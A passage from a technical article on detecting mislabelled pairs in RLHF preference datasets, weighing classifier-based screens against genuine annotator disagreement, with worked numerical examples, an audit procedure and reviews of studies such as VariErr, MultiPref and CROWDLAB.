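The first column leaves out pairs on which the annotators sided with the original label, so at most 64% of the unanimous contradictions were plain mistakes. The rule can therefore find mistakes in no more than about 4.5% of the dataset. This estimate is based on at most 40 pairs and includes debatable cases such as the board-game label.

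The remaining 36% also shows that the eight models share preferences or weaknesses. If each contradicted a random 20% of correct labels independently of the others, all eight would contradict the same correct label fewer than three times in a million. Adding more reward models to a committee therefore protects correct labels much less than it would if their errors were independent. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck a label when every model contradicts it, and assigning extra annotators when the models are split.

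*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* reported that an average of 6.16% of labels were wrong in 11 safety datasets. That figure counts labels changed by an algorithm that compares each label with those of similar texts, and people had not verified most of the changes. Seven of the datasets are different sets of labels for the same collection of online comments, and the other four contain conversations with AI systems. The share of changed labels ranged from 2.2% for the obscenity labels to 15.1% for Anthropic's harmlessness data.

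The 15.1% is probably not a rate of annotator mistakes. The annotators had said which of two conversations was less harmful. The researchers then split each pair and labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", although both could be harmful. This conversion made many labels wrong even where the annotator's comparison was right.

The study included one human check, on whether comments were toxic. In-house annotators judged 415 of 1,000 flagged labels and 189 of 1,000 unflagged labels to be wrong. The study divides 415 by the total of 604 and reports that the algorithm detected 68.7% of the errors. But the algorithm had flagged only 4.8% of the dataset, so each unflagged label in the sample represents about twenty times as many comments as a flagged one. Weighted by group size, flagged errors make up about 2% of all comments and unflagged errors about 18%, so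 the algorithm found roughly 10% of the errors.

An error rate of 19% among unflagged labels is also surprisingly high. The in-house annotators may have judged toxicity differently from the original raters. The study's estimate that its method saves 90% of human effort assumes that 3% of all comments are toxic but labelled non-toxic, and that assumption is hard to reconcile with this check.

Mauck and Mueller's product demonstration, the source of the piñata pair, shows the kind of error software can find but gives no error rate. In their second example, they consider the rejected response better "unless this LLM was intended to function as a dietitian", so whether even this label is wrong depends on what the assistant is for.

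### Auditing the flags

A team can estimate how well its own screen works by reviewing a sample of both groups:

1. Choose the flagging rule and apply it to the whole dataset. Record how many labels it flags.
2. Draw a random sample of flagged labels and a separate random sample of unflagged ones.
3. Mix the two samples, shuffle the order of the responses, and hide the given label, the score and the flag.
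4. Ask at least two reviewers to judge each pair independently, with "both are good" and "both are bad" among the options, and to write down a reason.
5. Where their judgement differs from the given label, reveal the label but not the flag, and ask whether any valid reason supports it. Count it as an error only if they find none, and record unclear cases separately.
6. Multiply the error rate in each sample by the size of the group it came from.

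Blinding matters because reviewers who know that a label was flagged may look harder for a fault. The fifth step keeps contested pairs from counting as errors just because the reviewers prefer the other response.

Suppose the team uses confident learning on the 10,000 labels above and gets 1,070 flags. Reviewers find 58 errors in a sample of 200 flagged labels and 13 in a sample of 600 unflagged ones:

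| | Labels | Sampled | Errors in sample | Estimated errors in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,070 | 200 | 58 (29%) | 310 |
| Unflagged | 8,930 | 600 | 13 (2.2%) | 193 |

The estimated precision is 29%, and the screen found about 310 of 503 errors, or 62%. The precision estimate is fairly reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 35%. The number of missed errors is much less certain because it is estimated from only 13 cases, and it could be from about 100 to 330.

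Most of the reviewing effort should therefore go to unflagged labels, which teams may be tempted to skip. Even if a sample of 100 unflagged labels contained no errors, the error rate among them all could still be 3%, or about 270 missed errors. Sampling more heavily from unflagged labels with scores just above the cutoff makes the estimate more precise, provided the team weights each score range by its size. Flipping some labels at random and counting how many the screen catches takes less work, but it will usually overstate how well the screen finds real errors.

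Reviewers need written criteria and will probably have to revise them. In the RVL-CDIP audit, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each page, and a project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" along with a sample of the "yes" answers. The team revised its criteria for about two years as new borderline cases appeared. An earlier review of a 16,000-page sample had estimated an error rate of 8.1%, while the full review of the same part of the data found 9.0%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* suggests that reviewers notice some errors only after seeing many similar documents. A preference audit may also miss such errors, such as a habit of choosing descriptions over instructions, unless reviewers see related pairs together.

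## When a high alternative-class probability reflects disagreement

On a contested pair, a label for the worse response may be a valid minority opinion. In most of the worked examples so far, every label for the worse response counted as a mistake.

### One set of labels, several explanations

Suppose 80% of the recorded labels on some kind of pair favour response A and 20% favour response B. The "B" labels could all be errors, if everyone prefers A and a fifth of the labels are slips, or all be correct, if a fifth of people prefer B and nobody slips. A classifier fitted to these labels gives A a probability of 0.80 in both cases, so a "B" label has a PAC of 0.80 and a silhouette score of −0.60.

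Let $q$ be the share of people who prefer A, and $e$ the probability that a slip reverses an annotator's choice. The "B" labels come from people who prefer A but slip, a share of $qe$, and from people who prefer B and don't slip, a share of $(1-q)(1-e)$. Therefore

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{label B}) = \frac{qe}{qe + (1-q)(1-e)}$$

The denominator is the total share of "B" labels, and the recorded labels reveal nothing beyond it. Every row of this table produces 20% "B" labels:

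| Slip rate | People who prefer A | "B" labels that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 5% | 83% | 21% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 44% |
| 15% | 93% | 70% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

A better classifier or a larger dataset doesn't remove the ambiguity. All five rows generate the same data with the same probabilities, so any method that uses only the texts and the recorded labels gives the same results for all of them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove more generally that if two situations produce the same anonymous choices, any test based on those choices has at least a 50% chance of giving the wrong answer in one of them.

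Saravanan and colleagues also allow for annotators who have no preference but must choose. If 60% of people prefer A and the other 40% pick at random, 80% of the labels again favour A. A "B" label is then one of the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, rather than a slip or a minority opinion. In one simulation, three kinds of dataset had identical patterns of choices, but the right response was to remove noise in one, personalise in another, and ask for more information in the third. A rule that used only the choices did little better than guessing among these three actions.

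Asking more people doesn't help distinguish errors from disagreement either. If about 80 of 100 annotators choose A, the other 20 could have made mistakes or could simply disagree. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) show in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that three noisy labels per item are enough for identifiability when there are two classes, but they assume that all the labels for an item are noisy versions of one true label, which rules out genuine disagreement. Without that assumption, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, choices between two responses don't determine how preferences vary across annotators.

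Clear-cut pairs provide a rough upper limit on the slip rate. If 95% of the labels agree on the clearest pairs in a dataset, at most 5% of the labels on those pairs are slips. If slips are no more common elsewhere, at most 21% of the "B" labels on an 80/20 pair are slips. The figure could be higher, because people probably slip more often on difficult pairs.

### A dataset with 2,000 contested pairs

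In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 pairs, each pair has one label and the slip rate is 5%. On 8,000 pairs, everyone prefers the same response. On the other 2,000, 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other. An ideal model predicts the share of labels each response would receive, so on the contested pairs it gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68.

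| | Labels against the majority | PAC of these labels | Errors | Valid minority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 400 | 0.95 | 400 | 0 |
| Contested pairs | 640 | 0.68 | 70 | 570 |
| Total | 1,040 | | 470 | 570 |

A screen that flags every PAC above 0.5 marks all 1,040 labels, and 45% of them are errors. Precision is this high because the model is far better than any real one. It was much lower in the earlier example, which had no contested pairs but used a model that was only 80% accurate. A cutoff of 0.9 flags only the 400 labels on clear pairs, all of which are errors. It misses the 70 errors among the minority labels and another 30 where an annotator who preferred the minority response accidentally chose the other one. Any cutoff low enough to catch those 30 would also flag labels that the model rates as more likely correct than not.

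The strict cutoff works only because the ideal model is less confident about contested pairs. If a model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.95 on every pair, the 0.9 cutoff flags all 1,040 labels, including all 570 valid minority labels.

Calibration wouldn't solve this, because the model's probabilities would be right on average but still wrong for both kinds of pair. The majority's choice matches 89.6% of all labels, so scaling the reward gaps would lower the PAC of each of the 1,040 labels from 0.95 to 0.896. A cutoff of 0.9 would then flag nothing, while a cutoff of 0.85 would flag everything it flagged before.

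### How often annotators disagree, and why

Zhang and colleagues studied whether reward models are less confident about contested pairs. They count a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge, and in HelpSteer2, 24% do. Different annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

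To find out why, the researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the list consistently, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

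| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
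| Faults in the responses, such as false statements | 14% | 24% |

In one example of an underspecified prompt, a user tells the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes how robust and scalable PostgreSQL is, while the other displays a database command prompt and asks what to do next. In an example about length, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Careful people could easily disagree about which response is better in both examples.

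The table is weaker evidence than it seems for Zhang and colleagues' view that most disagreement isn't simple noise. The researchers inferred the causes from the pairs, so if an annotator clicked the wrong response by accident and the two responses differed in length, that slip could be counted in the row for length. The last row also includes annotators who overlooked a false statement, which is arguably a labelling error. The study makes a good case that many of the disagreements *could* be reasonable, but it doesn't measure how many of the labels were slips.

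### Reward models are confident about divided pairs too

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from a language model with 8 billion parameters, and examined 500 held-out pairs from each. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's ratings. The average difference between its predicted ratings for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most called a tie, and 1.22 on diverging pairs. On pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the difference rose to 1.34, nearly as large as on the agreed pairs.

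They also tested whether a small reward gap identifies pairs that annotators disagree on. For a Bradley-Terry model, they ranked the pairs by how close the preferred response's probability was to 0.5. The distance from 0.5 is half the absolute value of the pair's silhouette score, so this is the closest thing to a direct test of silhouette scores on preference pairs, although it tests how well the scores detect disagreement, not labelling errors.

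The AUROC in this table is the chance that a divided pair looks more divided to the model than one of the other pairs:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
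| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance, possibly because the other pairs included agreed ties, which tend to have small gaps. Training on every annotator's label didn't improve the AUROC, though it should have helped because the training data then include the split votes. It made the MultiPref model less confident, but also on pairs where annotators agreed: the average probability of the response it favoured fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

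The condition that made the 0.9 cutoff safe therefore did not hold in these models. A valid minority label on a divided pair is likely to score about as badly as a mistaken label on a clear pair. But the AUROC summarises the whole ranking, while a strict cutoff uses only its extreme end, where the results could differ. The models were also small and fairly inaccurate, and a model trained on far more pairs might recognise more of the divided ones.

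Using an AI judge to review flags doesn't easily solve the problem, because the judge would often confirm a flag on a diverging pair by picking the response that one group of annotators preferred. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare the responses and recorded how often it picked a winner rather than calling a tie. On MultiPref, it did so for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs with an agreed winner. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

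### Reward models that predict disagreement

The last three rows of the table are distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In the mean-variance version, a response's reward follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean represents how good people find the response on average, and the standard deviation how much they differ. With independent rewards, the probability that someone prefers A is

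$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 92%. If both standard deviations are 3, it is 68%. The second case describes a response that is better on average but divides people, which a single reward gap can't express.

The choices alone can't determine these numbers either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A model trained only on which response won can therefore fit the data equally well with means 2 apart and standard deviations of 3, or with means 0.67 apart and standard deviations of 1.

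The earlier method in the table, from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, uses only the winner of each comparison. Zhang and colleagues also use ties and the strength of each preference. They treat a difference in reward below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. These fixed boundaries set the scale of the rewards, which the winners alone don't determine, and this may explain part of the improvement. The distribution-of-ratings model instead predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5, and a high probability of a 1 or a 5 counts as a sign that the response is divisive.

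Fang and colleagues set the scale by giving each response two extra labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people would put a response above the first and 50% above the second. Only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fit both percentages. The researchers report better reward models on four datasets with diverging preferences, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, they obtained the extra labels by applying cutoffs to scores from other reward models or AI judges, so the fitted spread may not match how much people actually disagree.

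Even the best AUROC, 0.648, is too low to protect most minority labels. Suppose 15% of pairs are strongly divided, as in HelpSteer2, and the model's predictions for divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. Setting aside the 20% of pairs that the model predicts are most divisive would then protect only about a third of the divided pairs.

The most extreme predictions may be more useful. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive the responses were. Of the 50 top-ranked prompts, 21 involved a dispute about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified. They did not check lower-ranked prompts for comparison.

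### What pruning does to a 70/30 pair

In a Bradley-Terry model, the size of the reward gap is the only place where disagreement can be stored. If 70% of people prefer A and nobody slips, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Removing minority labels makes it larger:

| Share of minority labels removed | Labels left for A and B | Best-fitting reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 and 30 | 0.85 |
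| Half | 70 and 15 | 1.54 |
| 90% | 70 and 3 | 3.15 |
| All | 70 and 0 | No finite value |

Once every label favours A, the training loss keeps falling as the reward gap between A and B grows, and no finite gap brings it to zero. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that approach 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and pruning contested pairs encourages this failure.

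In practice, something such as the end of training or a penalty on large scores stops the gap from growing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared scores because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. Before pruning, the fitted gap for a single 70/30 pair is 0.83 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.85 with $\lambda = 0.001$, so the penalty hardly matters. After pruning, the gap is 3.9 with the larger penalty and 5.8 with the smaller one, so it depends mainly on the penalty and no longer on how many people preferred A.

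Repeated screening makes this worse. If the first round removes half of the minority labels from a pair with a 70/30 split, a model retrained on the remaining labels gives the remaining minority labels a PAC of 70/85, or 0.82, up from 0.70. A cutoff of 0.8 that kept those labels in the first round would remove them in the second.

A larger gap might seem harmless if A would have won anyway. But pruning can also change which response gets the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators differ, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. (The proof assumes that all pairs of responses are compared equally often.) Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

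| Response | Average probability of winning, all labels | After removing all minority labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.225 | 0 |

With all labels, B ranks highest, since everyone puts it first or second. After pruning, A ranks highest, although 45% of people consider it the worst. Pruning has changed how the reward model weighs people's preferences, and a team that thinks it is only removing errors may not notice. Someone who believes the majority should win every comparison would call the change an improvement, because 55% prefer A to B. Training on majority votes has the same effect, but screening can cause it even when each pair has only one label.

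### Whose labels disappear

Minority preferences may belong mostly to one group of annotators, in which case pruning would remove many of that group's labels rather than a few from everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers have little use for information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. They outnumber the low-income customers who depend on that information, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often.

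Numbers show what screening would add to this. Suppose low-income customers provide 20% of 10,000 labels, 1,000 of the labels concern the grant, and everyone slips 5% of the time. High-income customers all prefer responses without the grant information, low-income customers all prefer responses with it, and the two groups agree on everything else. An ideal model with a PAC cutoff of 0.5 then flags these labels:

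| | Labels | Flagged | Flagged labels that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income customers | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 400 |
| Low-income customers | 2,000 | 280 (14%) | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 680 | 490 |

All 190 correct labels that the screen flags come from low-income customers, even though its overall precision of 72% looks excellent for a screen of this kind. They are the only labels in which anyone deliberately favoured mentioning the grant, and removing every flagged label would leave none in favour of it. A developer who compared flag rates might also conclude that low-income customers were almost three times as careless, when both groups made mistakes equally often.

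Annotators can also disagree because they received different instructions. HH-RLHF includes some comparisons in which annotators looked for the more helpful response and others in which they looked for the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. If helpfulness labels outnumber harmlessness labels on some topic, a harmlessness label that correctly favours a refusal can get a high PAC. Grouping the scores by instruction would reveal this if the dataset records which instruction was used.

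*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that does almost the reverse of screening. It takes the preferences of a known minority group, discards those that agree with a general reward model, and trains a reward model for the group on the remaining third to half. A silhouette screen based on the general model would flag many of the labels this method keeps. Some of those labels are presumably mistakes, and the selection would increase their share of the training data.

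### One true preference or many

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise usually assume that a correct preference exists. Pan and colleagues give each response a "true preference" and define noise as the chance that the recorded feedback differs from it. *CleanRM* (2026), which relies on a few clean labels, makes the same assumption, so an annotator who chooses a response for its emotional support can count as wrong.

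Much of the field uses a looser version, summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), in which each pair has a stable probability that one response is preferred and individual labels vary around it. This version doesn't justify removing minority labels. If the target probability is 0.70, a dataset with 30% minority labels estimates it correctly, and removing some of those labels makes the estimate too high.

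The assumption of a single truth is most convincing when the pair has a factual answer. If one program runs and the other crashes, an annotator who prefers the crashing one has probably missed something. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end concern observable facts, such as how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, and disagreement there probably means that someone made a mistake. Guidelines can define the tasks in the middle well, but some cases remain ambiguous. Tasks at the other end require judgements that draw on personal beliefs and experience, such as whether a text is sexist. Preference datasets contain pairs from the whole scale, which is a reason not to use the same cutoff for code and poetry.

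Keeping every label would also be a mistake. Kraus and Kroll criticise the view that all answers to a subjective question are equally valid, because inattention and unclear guidelines produce noise in subjective tasks too.

A developer may also want to satisfy most users. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, concedes that minority labels can be mistakes or subjective judgements and that "correct" is sometimes hard to define. It still aims to reduce the influence of minority labels so that the model follows the labels that best match the general public's preferences. That is a coherent goal for a product, but it doesn't mean the minority labels are errors.

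Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take the opposing view furthest in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. *Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself", and they argue that datasets should preserve valid variation because it reflects the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves a model's performance. They compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, which misleads if it leaves out part of the population. They admit that it is still difficult in practice to tell such variation from labelling errors. They also cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. The table of causes doesn't support that figure, since its row for errors refers to faults in the responses.

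A more practical argument for the same view is that forcing people to agree can make labels less accurate. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers defined categories of television violence so strictly that their annotators agreed very well. The scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have agreed with that, so the labels were consistent but didn't measure what people mean by violence.

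*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes a pair as an error if the chosen response has a lower quality rating than the rejected one, because the rating contradicts the preference label. It keeps pairs where annotators disagree only about how much better the chosen response is, such as when one rates the two responses "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad". This check is sensible where ratings exist, but it doesn't allow for disagreement about which response is better.

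Whether a minority answer is an error depends partly on what the annotators were asked to do. If they were told to "choose the response you prefer", a sincere minority answer is a correct label. A developer who removes it is choosing whose preferences to follow, and should defend that choice. If annotators were told to apply a written policy, such as preferring a refusal whenever a request could be dangerous, one who followed personal taste has made a labelling error, and the developer can legitimately impose one standard. Some decisions also have to be uniform. Xu and colleagues give the example of a court, which must issue one binding ruling but can publish the dissenting opinions with it. Similarly, a developer could train on one standard and keep the original labels.

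Even then, silhouette screening applies the wrong standard if most annotators didn't follow the policy. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to refuse if any user thinks it should. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer that the assistant comply with a borderline request and 30% prefer that it refuse. The policy requires a refusal, but a model trained on these labels predicts compliance, so the labels that match the policy get a high PAC.

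## Extra information that separates errors from disagreement

A flagged label may be a mistake or a sincere minority opinion, and a team can't tell which from the recorded choices alone. It has to collect more information, such as another label, a written reason, or a record of who gave the label and how long they took.

### A second label

In the earlier dataset of 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them contested, an ideal model flagged 1,040 labels, of which 470 (45%) were slips. To see how much a second label can add, suppose the team gets one for each flagged pair, either from a different annotator or from the original one, who has forgotten the pair. Everyone still slips 5% of the time.

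| Who gives the second label | Second label | Flagged labels | Share that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different annotator | Opposes the first | 815 | 52% |
| Different annotator | Agrees with the first | 225 | 19% |
| Original annotator | Opposes the first | 475 | 94% |
| Original annotator | Agrees with the first | 565 | 4% |

If a different annotator disagrees with a flagged label, that does little to show whether the label was a slip or a minority opinion, because most people would disagree with either. Agreement is more useful because two people rarely slip on the same pair, so a matching label from a second annotator makes a slip unlikely. Asking the original annotator again is the most informative, since it compares the label with that person's own preference.

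Real annotators are less consistent than this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot responses that draw on stored facts about the user, asked ten participants to repeat their choices after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The changed answers included moves to "about the same" as well as reversals. If a second answer matched the annotator's real preference only 74% of the time, an opposing answer in the example would mean a 70% chance of error instead of 94%.

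Some of this inconsistency comes from people who have no preference to repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Of 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart, they judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences made up on the spot. They inferred this from the content and did not ask the annotators. A changed answer is evidence against a stable preference, but it doesn't show that the second answer is the right one.

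If an annotator gives the same answer when asked again, a slip is unlikely, but the annotator may still have misread the criterion. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can answer the same way every time, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this.

The second label should include a tie option. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs and could mark ties. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%, so most of their disagreements involved a tie. If they had been forced to pick a winner, they would have seemed to prefer opposite responses on some of those pairs.

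### Attention and time

Repeated pairs can also show whether an annotator is paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator reads a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random. Even a careful reader has a probability $\delta$ of answering at random the second time. The two answers then agree with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

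Companies more often compare annotators with an expert, which works poorly on close calls. If the annotator and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring response A, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and someone clicking at random agrees 50% of the time. By contrast, with $\delta = 0.2$, the careful annotator agrees with their own earlier answer 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal expert check would need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of the four preference datasets they examined.

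The advantage of repeats depends on $\delta$ being small. If the participants who repeated 68% of their choices were all paying full attention, $\delta$ would be 0.64, and careful annotators would be much harder to tell from random ones. The response order also has to change between the two occasions, or someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies another common check, in which the team mixes in "golden questions" whose answers it already knows. An annotator who always clicks at random passes five such questions, with two options each, only 3% of the time. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time and clicks at random otherwise passes all five 59% of the time. Golden questions can therefore rule out constant random clicking but not a lapse on one particular pair.

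The time an annotator spends on a comparison is better evidence about a single label, because nobody can compare two long responses in three seconds. But a random click matches the annotator's preference half the time, so a label given that quickly is weak evidence of the preference and may still be correct.

Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings even among annotators who passed attention checks. Excluding inconsistent annotators also changes the results. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

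### Written reasons and peer review

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the VariErr dataset to test whether written reasons can separate errors from disagreement. The task is language inference, in which an annotator decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give an item several labels, and produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

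At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw everyone's explanations, including their own, without names, and made 7,732 validity judgements. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if every annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it. By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors.

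In one item, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" apiece, and the hypothesis says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text said 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected the explanation, since a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum, but two of the three colleagues accepted it. In other cases, annotators still accepted their own explanations when most colleagues rejected them. This happened with 92 of the 153 explanations for "neither" that either their writer or most colleagues rejected.

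Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well various methods ranked the errors ahead of the other labels. Average precision summarises a ranking's precision at every depth, and a random ranking scores about the same as the error rate.

| Ranking method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the explanations | 17.6 |
| Average probability of the label during training (best training-dynamics method) | 22.8 |
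| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 31.3 |
| Label counts from 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 |
| Label counts from the four annotators | 40.8 |
| Number of approvals from peers | 46.5 |
| Label counts from the four annotators, with ties broken by the training-dynamics score | 50.4 |

The training-dynamics method is most like silhouette screening because it ranks labels by the probability a classifier gives them, though its classifier was trained on those labels. By itself it was only moderately better than chance, but it improved the label counts by almost ten points. This suggests that a classifier's score is more useful for choosing among labels with equal support than for finding errors on its own.

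However, the definition of an error gives label counts an advantage. A label chosen by one annotator becomes an error when that person rejects their own explanation, while a label chosen by all four becomes an error only if all four reject theirs. Annotators rejected about 11% of their own explanations. If these rejections were independent, a label with one explanation would be an error 11% of the time, and a label with two only about 1% of the time. Some of the success of label counts and peer approvals therefore comes from counting explanations.

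Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed VariErr with two definitions of error. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error when departures from the consensus counted as errors, but about a third lower odds when only labels whose annotators rejected their own explanation counted. A screen for unusual labels would therefore flag many that their annotators still defend.

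Their results also cast doubt on using an author's rejection of their own explanation as the standard. Whether a judge accepted an explanation varied much more with the judge (a standard deviation of 1.08 in log-odds) than with the explanation's author (0.13), so annotators with many "errors" may have been stricter judges of their own work. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but they are a reason to have peers review the explanations too.

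### Newer models as reviewers

The GPT results date from 2024. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) repeated the test with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, which wrote their own explanations for every possible label and then scored them. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did best, with an average precision of 26.8 after reading the explanations of all four models. The two smallest models scored close to chance. GPT-4 reached 31.3, but it had read the annotators' own reasons, which probably helped. Much stronger models are available now, so neither figure shows what a current model could do.

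Zuo and colleagues also removed the labels that the models had rejected and trained small classifiers on the rest. RoBERTa's F1 score for predicting the labels of 100 crowdworkers rose from 0.625 to as much as 0.676. Removing the labels rejected by the annotators who had assigned them lowered it to 0.613. But in 11 of the 12 settings where models chose which labels to remove, RoBERTa became less accurate at predicting how the crowdworkers had split. The models may have removed some valid minority labels along with the errors.

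*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses a language model to find errors in emotion and morality labels. The prompt includes an item with its given label among the examples, and the model then labels the same item. If the model doesn't copy the given label, the method treats that label as an error and replaces it with the model's answer. On preference pairs, the model might also fail to copy a valid minority label, which the method would then replace.

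### Combining a classifier with annotators' reliability

If several people label some of the pairs, a team can estimate how reliable each annotator is and combine their votes with the classifier's probability. CROWDLAB, a method from Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, takes a weighted average:

$$\hat p = \frac{w_M\, p_M + \sum_j w_j\, p_j}{w_M + \sum_j w_j}$$

Here $p_M$ is the classifier's held-out probability for the given label. Each annotator $j$ contributes $p_j$, which is $P$ if they chose that label and $1-P$ if they chose the other one, where $P$ is the average rate of agreement with the majority vote. The weights compare everyone with a baseline that always predicts the most common class. On preference pairs in random order that baseline is right half the time, so the weights simplify to

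$$w_j = 2g_j - 1, \qquad w_M = (2A_M - 1)\sqrt{\bar m}$$

where $g_j$ is how often annotator $j$ agrees with others, $A_M$ is the classifier's accuracy against majority votes, and $\bar m$ is the average number of labels per pair.

Suppose a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.15, so its silhouette score is −0.70. The original annotator chose the label and two others voted against it. With $P$ and every $g_j$ at 0.75, $A_M$ at 0.70 and 1.2 labels per pair, each annotator's weight is 0.50 and the classifier's is 0.44. The combined probability is 0.36, which gives a silhouette score of −0.29. The label now looks less suspicious than it did from the classifier alone, despite the two votes against it, because averaging pulls the classifier's extreme probability towards the middle. The combined probability is more useful for ranking labels than for estimating the probability of error.

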